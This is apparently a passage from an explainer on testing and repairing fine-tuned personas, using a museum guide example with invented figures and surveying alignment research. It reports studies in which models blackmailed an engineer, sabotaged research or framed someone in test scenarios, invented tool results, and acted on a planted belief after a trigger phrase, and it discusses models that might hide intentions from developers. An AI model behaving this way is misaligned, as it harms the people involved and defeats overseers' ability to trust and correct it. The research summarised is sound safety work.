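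In five other scenarios, including one in which it could make unauthorised payments to an AI, the fine-tuned model behaved much like the original. In the seventh, it began to invent tool results, which made the comparison useless. The sample is small, and this stage did not include the prompted model. Still, the results suggest that a belief can pass the usual tests of depth yet affect behaviour only when something in the context triggers it. In an informal chat, the model was willing to help a user delete an annoying AI until the user mentioned that the AI was a "long-horizon agent", a phrase from the training documents.

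### Errors that end with the prompt and errors that last

For a deployer, the useful question is what remains when the character is gone. The museum can ask about scurvy in character, challenge the answer, and then ask again with no persona prompt. It should do this with many period errors, but one is enough to show the patterns. These figures are invented:

| Answers that blame damp air | In character | After "Are you sure?" | No persona prompt |
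|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with a captain prompt | 90% | 14% | 0% |
| Model fine-tuned on a few hundred chats | 92% | 17% | 1% |
| Model trained on 10,000 ship's documents | 95% | 70% | 45% |

The last figure in the first row is the original model's rate. The captain's error stops when the prompt is removed, however sincere he sounds or appears to be on a probe. The captain therefore gives the museum no reason to retest the same model before using it for worksheets. He is still a problem in the galleries, where nine in ten visitors hear the wrong cause of scurvy and few will ask whether he is sure.

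The fine-tuned Darwin shows the pattern in the second row. This pattern also suggests that the model is playing a role, but here the museum has to measure the last column because the weights have changed. The third row shows a change that remains without the prompt, so it may carry over to every other use of those weights, including the governess and the worksheets.

A low figure in the last column is weaker evidence when the weights have changed, because a model can hold a planted belief only while playing a particular character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes a model trained on documents that describe Qwen3 as believing a certain false claim. The model acted on the claim only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. As with the preference for wolves, a test with an empty prompt could miss the belief. The museum should therefore also ask about scurvy with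 the original guide's and the governess's prompts, and in tasks that don't mention ships.

The challenge test is also worth running on the captain's correct answers. In the Darwin study, the fine-tuned models explicitly stood by only 65% of the true statements that their characters would have accepted. Suppose the captain tells a visitor that Vermeer painted *Girl with a Pearl Earring*, then backs down when she says that her guidebook credits Rembrandt. The captain would pass the museum's single-turn test but could still leave her believing that Rembrandt painted it.

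## Repairing a failure and deciding whether to deploy

The museum now has a list of the captain's faults. He corrects too few visitors when a system prompt creates him. When fine-tuning creates him, he does well on plain sentences, badly on quiz cards and worse still when he sends emails. The museum can repair him, restrict what he does or give up on him. It makes sense to start with the repair that takes the least work, including the work of redoing any tests it makes out of date.

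| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite or narrow the persona prompt | The input | A few hours of writing | Corrections and character under the new prompt |
| Remove or rewrite training data | The next fine-tuned model | Curators' time and a new training run | Everything measured on the fine-tuned model |
| Constrain the training | How far the weights move, or in which direction | A new run, and perhaps a duller captain | The same, plus how well he learned the role |
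| Train again on good examples | The weights of the finished model | A short extra run | The same, with cues from both rounds of training |
| Change the earlier training | The model that everyone starts from | More than most deployers can pay | Everything, starting with the baseline |

### Rewriting the prompt

Editing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so results under the other prompts remain valid. The museum can add to the captain's prompt that he knows the whole collection and cut the line about his parrot. It can also narrow the role, so that he tells sea stories in character but discusses the paintings in a plainer voice. If the museum runs the model on its own machines, it could also try activation capping, which limits drift without training.

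A repair that is easy to make can still need a large test. The best of the museum's three captain wordings corrected 88% of the claims, 4 points fewer than the default guide. With 500 claims and two independent sets of answers, the 95% interval for that loss runs from about 0 to 8 points, so the museum can't tell whether the loss is under 5. If the measured loss stayed at 4, the museum would need roughly 7,000 claims to bring the top of the interval below 5. Comparing the guides claim by claim would reduce that number, but the time might be better spent improving the prompt.

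Prompting is a poor way to fix a fault in the weights. An instruction to take care over quiz cards might raise the captain's score, but the fault would return if someone deleted the instruction. If the museum has used inoculation prompting, a new instruction against flattery might even trigger it.

### Rewriting the data

The quiz cards came from one supplier, who wrote 1,000 of the 5,000 conversations. The museum could delete those conversations and train again, which would remove the wrong answers but leave no examples of how the captain should handle a quiz card. Rewriting the conversations would take more work, but it would provide correct examples.

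Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to repair a fault in Anthropic's models and found that the content of a rewritten answer can matter a great deal. They used fictional scenarios that offered Claude Sonnet 4 an unethical way to reach its goal. Across three such tests, the model blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime 22% of the time. The team generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%.

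The team then regenerated the answers with an extra instruction, such as to be open about uncertainty and work within established rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its reasons more often in the second. Training on the best version of the second set reduced the rate to about 3%.

A dataset much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, did better still. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations gave a rate of roughly 1%, about the same as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios modelled on the test. Most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

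For the museum, this suggests that a rewritten quiz card should explain how scholars know Vermeer painted the picture, not just mark the visitor's answer wrong. Nobody has shown that a result about blackmail applies to art history, but the longer answers would take little extra effort.

Kutasov and colleagues also give a good reason to keep the museum's 500 test claims out of the training data. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios, so the training had mainly made the test less informative.

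### Constraining the training

Sometimes nobody can find the bad examples, or the data is too useful to throw away. The museum can then change how the model learns from it. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared methods that a company selling fine-tuning could apply to its customers' training runs. The abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists four defences:

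- **A KL penalty**, a cost for moving away from the original model's answers.
- **A penalty on internal activity**, which charges for changes in the activations instead of the answers.
- **Preventative steering**, here with a persona vector for "evil".
- **Interleaving**, which mixes good general-purpose examples into the training data.

The full paper adds inoculation prompting. The team fine-tuned two Qwen models on insecure code or on subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. It then tested them on eight general questions, each in three formats, and on questions from the training subject. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four datasets:

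| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the training subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Penalty on internal activity | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
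| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Both versions of interleaving added only 5% more data. To select examples, the team looked for good answers that misaligned models find much harder to predict than an aligned model does:

score = (average loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model

(The team adds a small constant to the denominator so that answers with an unusually low loss don't dominate.) For example, an answer with a hypothetical loss of 2.4 under the misaligned models and 1.2 under the aligned one scores 1.0. An answer with losses of 1.3 and 1.2 scores 0.08 and would teach the model little about how to stay aligned. Refusals scored highly but led the model to give incoherent answers, so the team filtered them out.

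Kaczér and colleagues recommend interleaving with selected examples, partly because it leaves the behaviour in the training subject intact, and they want a defence that still lets customers teach a model what they choose. If the museum's conversations teach the captain to accept wrong answers about paintings, the museum will want to remove that behaviour, but interleaving may protect only his advice about money. The KL penalty roughly halved the harmful answers in the training subject, but correcting the conversations is the more direct remedy.

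The defences also differ in how much they interfere with learning. The team invented an arithmetic task in which symbols swap meanings, so that a plus sign might mean "multiply". On the three versions with swapped symbols, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model with the KL penalty stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of (44.6% compared with 41.6%). Preventative steering did no harm on either task. But when the team trained a smaller model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers instead of supplying them, steering at the same strength cut accuracy from 90.7% to 38.3%, below the 66.3% the model had scored before any training.

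The KL penalty probably does most harm when the original model would hardly ever give the right answer. This may be mildly true of a sea captain's way of talking, so the museum should check that a model trained with the penalty still sounds like a captain. Each of these figures comes from a single training run, except those from the reinforcement-learning experiment.

Kaczér and colleagues mainly tested how well these defences limit the damage from bad data. The museum also worries that good data about paintings will weaken an old habit in other subjects. The most relevant result on this comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which trained several small chat models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of attacks on one jailbreak test rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training kept the rate at about 2%.

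Few deployers have their developer's post-training data. The museum could instead ask the original guide to correct false claims about sculpture, coins and furniture. The museum could then check the answers and mix 250 of them into the captain's 5,000 conversations. Kaczér and colleagues similarly used the original model's own answers to general prompts, which reduced misalignment about as well as random examples from a published dataset did.

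A company that fine-tunes through a closed service may have few of these options. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest a lower learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment in their experiments and kept 97.7% of task performance. Companies with more control can also stop training early or train only the last layers.

### Training again on good examples

If the captain is already trained, the museum could try repairing it with more training instead of starting again. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which misaligned it, and then trained it further on secure code. After 30 steps, using only 120 examples, 0% of the model's answers to OpenAI's open-ended questions were misaligned. OpenAI calls this "emergent re-alignment" and reports that good data on unrelated subjects can work too.

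*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) supports that last point with experiments on three open models. The team misaligned each model with 12 datasets, then retrained each misaligned version on each of 12 sets of good data. Misalignment was low afterwards in most of the 144 combinations, whether or not the good data resembled the bad.

The speed of the recovery may partly reflect the length of the answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, the 40 good examples that seemed to repair a Qwen model were much longer than the bad ones, and the apparent repair depended largely on that difference. So if the museum retrains its captain, the new training answers should be about as long as the old ones.

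Retraining on good examples may also leave a fault that standard questions miss. After 10,000 good chat examples, Dubiński and colleagues still found misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code. This is consistent with OpenAI's 0%, which was measured on open-ended questions. OpenAI's good examples were also code rather than chat, so they may have corrected the behaviour in the format where it was learned. The museum should therefore retrain on correct quiz cards, since more plain conversations might raise the captain's average without correcting its answers on the cards. Interleaving calls for the same caution, because mixing in good data can also leave a fault that appears only when a cue is present.

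When the cue is known, there is a more direct method. In a post on *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam and Shah describe how they closed the gap that inoculation prompting leaves behind. They worked with three open models trained on bad advice with an inoculation prompt. The procedure is short:

1. Collect about 200 of the model's answers without the inoculation prompt, when it behaves well.
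2. Put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions.
3. Train the model for one pass to give the answers from step 1 to the questions from step 2.

Before this training, the models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Afterwards, the rate was close to zero. The team also tried 17 other system prompts, including rewordings and indirect ones such as a request to talk like a sports professional among friends. Misalignment fell to 4% or less on nearly all of them, but stayed higher on two of the three datasets when the prompt bluntly told the model to be malicious and evil. Training on 200 ordinary instructions and answers helped much less, so most of the improvement came from matching the answers.

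The museum could collect the captain's replies to 200 false claims written as plain sentences, discard the few wrong ones, and train the model to give the remaining replies when the same claims appear on quiz cards. None of these claims can come from the test, or the model will have trained on the test. Afterwards, the museum has to test the model on the other cues too, including any that this training may have added. The method can't fix a failure whose cue nobody has found, and it copies whatever the model does without the cue, good or bad.

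### Changing the earlier training

All of these repairs happen after the developer has finished with the model. Some developers are trying to make the original behaviour harder to change, and their results should interest deployers choosing a model to build on.

Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude's blackmail mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training had been chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a task. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was also much more likely to misbehave when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude. This suggests that the safety training had tied some of the good behaviour to the character called Claude, so deploying the model under another name may weaken that behaviour.

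In response, the team trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator explains its thinking. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The team also made a smaller change, adding descriptions of tools to ordinary safety conversations. The tools were of no use in those conversations, but the models improved faster on the blackmail tests. The museum could do the same with little effort by putting its email tool in the system prompts of some of the captain's training conversations.

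*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, March 2026) tested a similar idea and got a much less encouraging result. It trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 synthetic documents about AIs that choose well, and another on as many about AIs that choose badly. It then trained both copies, and a third that had seen no such documents, to reason through mathematics and code. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked as expected. In realistic chats and tasks with tools, the copy trained on documents about good choices did not consistently do better than the copy trained on documents about bad ones, and on one benchmark it did worse.

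Both findings could be right. Anthropic's documents explain a whole character and its reasons, and safety training followed them. OpenAI used another group's scenarios, in which an AI picks one of two actions, and left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. A deployer can at least conclude that training a model on good documents doesn't guarantee good behaviour with tools. The scenarios came from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026), which reports that harmless fine-tuning moves a model back towards the rate of misalignment it had before post-training. Under such fine-tuning, models whose training material about AI was all positive became better aligned, while models trained on extra negative material about AI became worse.

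*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* intervenes even earlier, during pretraining. It trains models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and adds a comment to about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment is in the first person, averages 53 tokens and evaluates the preceding text against a written constitution. Half of the annotated text is harmful and half harmless, so that the commentator doesn't appear only alongside harmful material. A special assistant token precedes each comment. Post-training then uses answers in the same style to tie the chat assistant to the commentator, a step called persona binding.

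In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, models trained on the comments throughout pretraining chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than models trained on them only at the end. With a smaller model and less data, the gap had been about 4 points. For resistance to jailbreaks, adding the comments only at the end worked as well or better. The chemistry training weakened both, but the models with comments from the start kept their lead in the dilemmas. They had no clear advantage in resisting jailbreaks.

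This is some of the best evidence that early training can make a value last longer, but it isn't yet reliable. The models are tiny by current standards, and because they often hedged or refused when writing freely, the team measured their values from the probabilities they gave to fixed options. Some findings also changed as the work grew. In preliminary results from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Minder, Jiao and colleagues reported 63% fewer successful attacks than for an ordinary model, and found that the benefit disappeared if post-training used a different token for the assistant. In the larger study, matching the token mattered little, and the style of the answers mattered more.

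The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* raises a different worry about synthetic documents, that they could lead a model to distrust its developers and hide its intentions from them. Language models are good at recognising who or what wrote a text, so a capable enough model might notice that many cheerful stories about AI in its training data are fabricated. It would then need a self-image that fits this discovery, and might adopt one from fiction, such as the child who grows up to rebel against parents who lied about the world. The post calls this argument speculative. It favours documents like Claude's constitution, which set out principles without trying to change what the model believes about the world.

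One reply says that there is no evidence for this, and that a model without a positive start seems more likely to resent its later training. It suggests that developers could tell the model that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. It also cites Slocum and colleagues, who found that describing a source as reliable or unreliable made little difference to whether a model absorbed a planted fact. The author answers that those experiments used about 20 million tokens, compared with 11 billion in alignment pretraining, and that the most blatant falsehoods were represented differently inside the model.

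Another reply is that the model is unlikely to be in a position to object. It would have to understand its own situation while still in pretraining, or remember the documents in detail later, and by then it would have seen many other kinds of synthetic text. The author accepts the first half of this but thinks models will care more about fabrications about the world than about synthetic maths exercises. The author's argument describes a mechanism without evidence that it operates, so it supports labelling the documents honestly, which both sides favour, but hardly justifies abandoning the method. It also seems to apply less to the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, which are assessments of real web pages rather than accounts of invented events.

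### The museum's decision

The table below compares the results before any repair with the museum's two conditions, a floor of 85% and a loss of at most 5 points. All the figures are invented, and each row is based on 500 claims. The loss is measured by comparing the captain with the original guide in the same setting.

| Setting | Claims corrected (95% interval) | Loss | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
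| Default guide, plain chat | 92% (90–94%) | – | Pass |
| Captain from a persona prompt, plain chat | 81% (78–84%) | 11 points | Fail |
| Fine-tuned captain, plain chat | 94% (92–96%) | −2 points (a gain) | Pass |
| Fine-tuned captain, quiz cards from the training data | 71% (67–75%) | 13 points | Fail |
| Fine-tuned captain, emails sent with tools | 68% (64–72%) | 17 points | Fail |

Averaging the last three rows would hide the fine-tuned captain's failures on quiz cards. If 90% of visitors' claims come in plain chat, 8% on quiz cards and 2% in requests for emails, he corrects 91.6% overall and the original guide 91.2%, so on that average he comfortably passes both conditions. But the visitors with quiz cards are mostly schoolchildren, and their wrong answers would go uncorrected, or even be confirmed, 29% of the time.

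The average also depends on the mix of visitors. If school parties in June raise the share of quiz cards to 40% while emails stay at 2%, the captain's overall rate falls to about 84%, below the floor, even though the model has not changed. The rates in the separate rows would still be correct.

So the museum can deploy the fine-tuned captain only for plain chat in the subjects it has tested. Software has to enforce this limit, because visitors won't keep to it on their own. The software should remove the captain's access to the email tool and block quiz cards from its input. The museum can't simply hand those jobs to the original guide, which corrected only 84% of the claims on quiz cards and 85% in emails, because neither result shows that it meets the floor. For now, staff can answer the emails, and the museum can try consistency training on the quiz cards. That training would change the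 weights, so the museum would have to retest every row for the fine-tuned captain, including the one it passed.

The museum should decide in advance what else will trigger a retest:

- anyone edits the system prompt, trains the model further or gives it a new tool
- the supplier replaces the underlying model
- the museum adds a language, a kind of visitor or a part of the collection that the test did not cover
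- visitors start to use a format that isn't on the list of tested cues
- the weekly sample of conversations turns up more uncorrected errors than the test predicted.

A supplier may replace a model without telling its customers, so the museum also needs a routine check. It could put the same 100 claims to the captain every Monday. If his true correction rate is still 94%, he will usually correct at least 89 of them, so a lower score would justify rerunning the full test. A sample this small would often fail to reveal a 3-point fall in the rate, so the museum should still repeat the full test from time to time.
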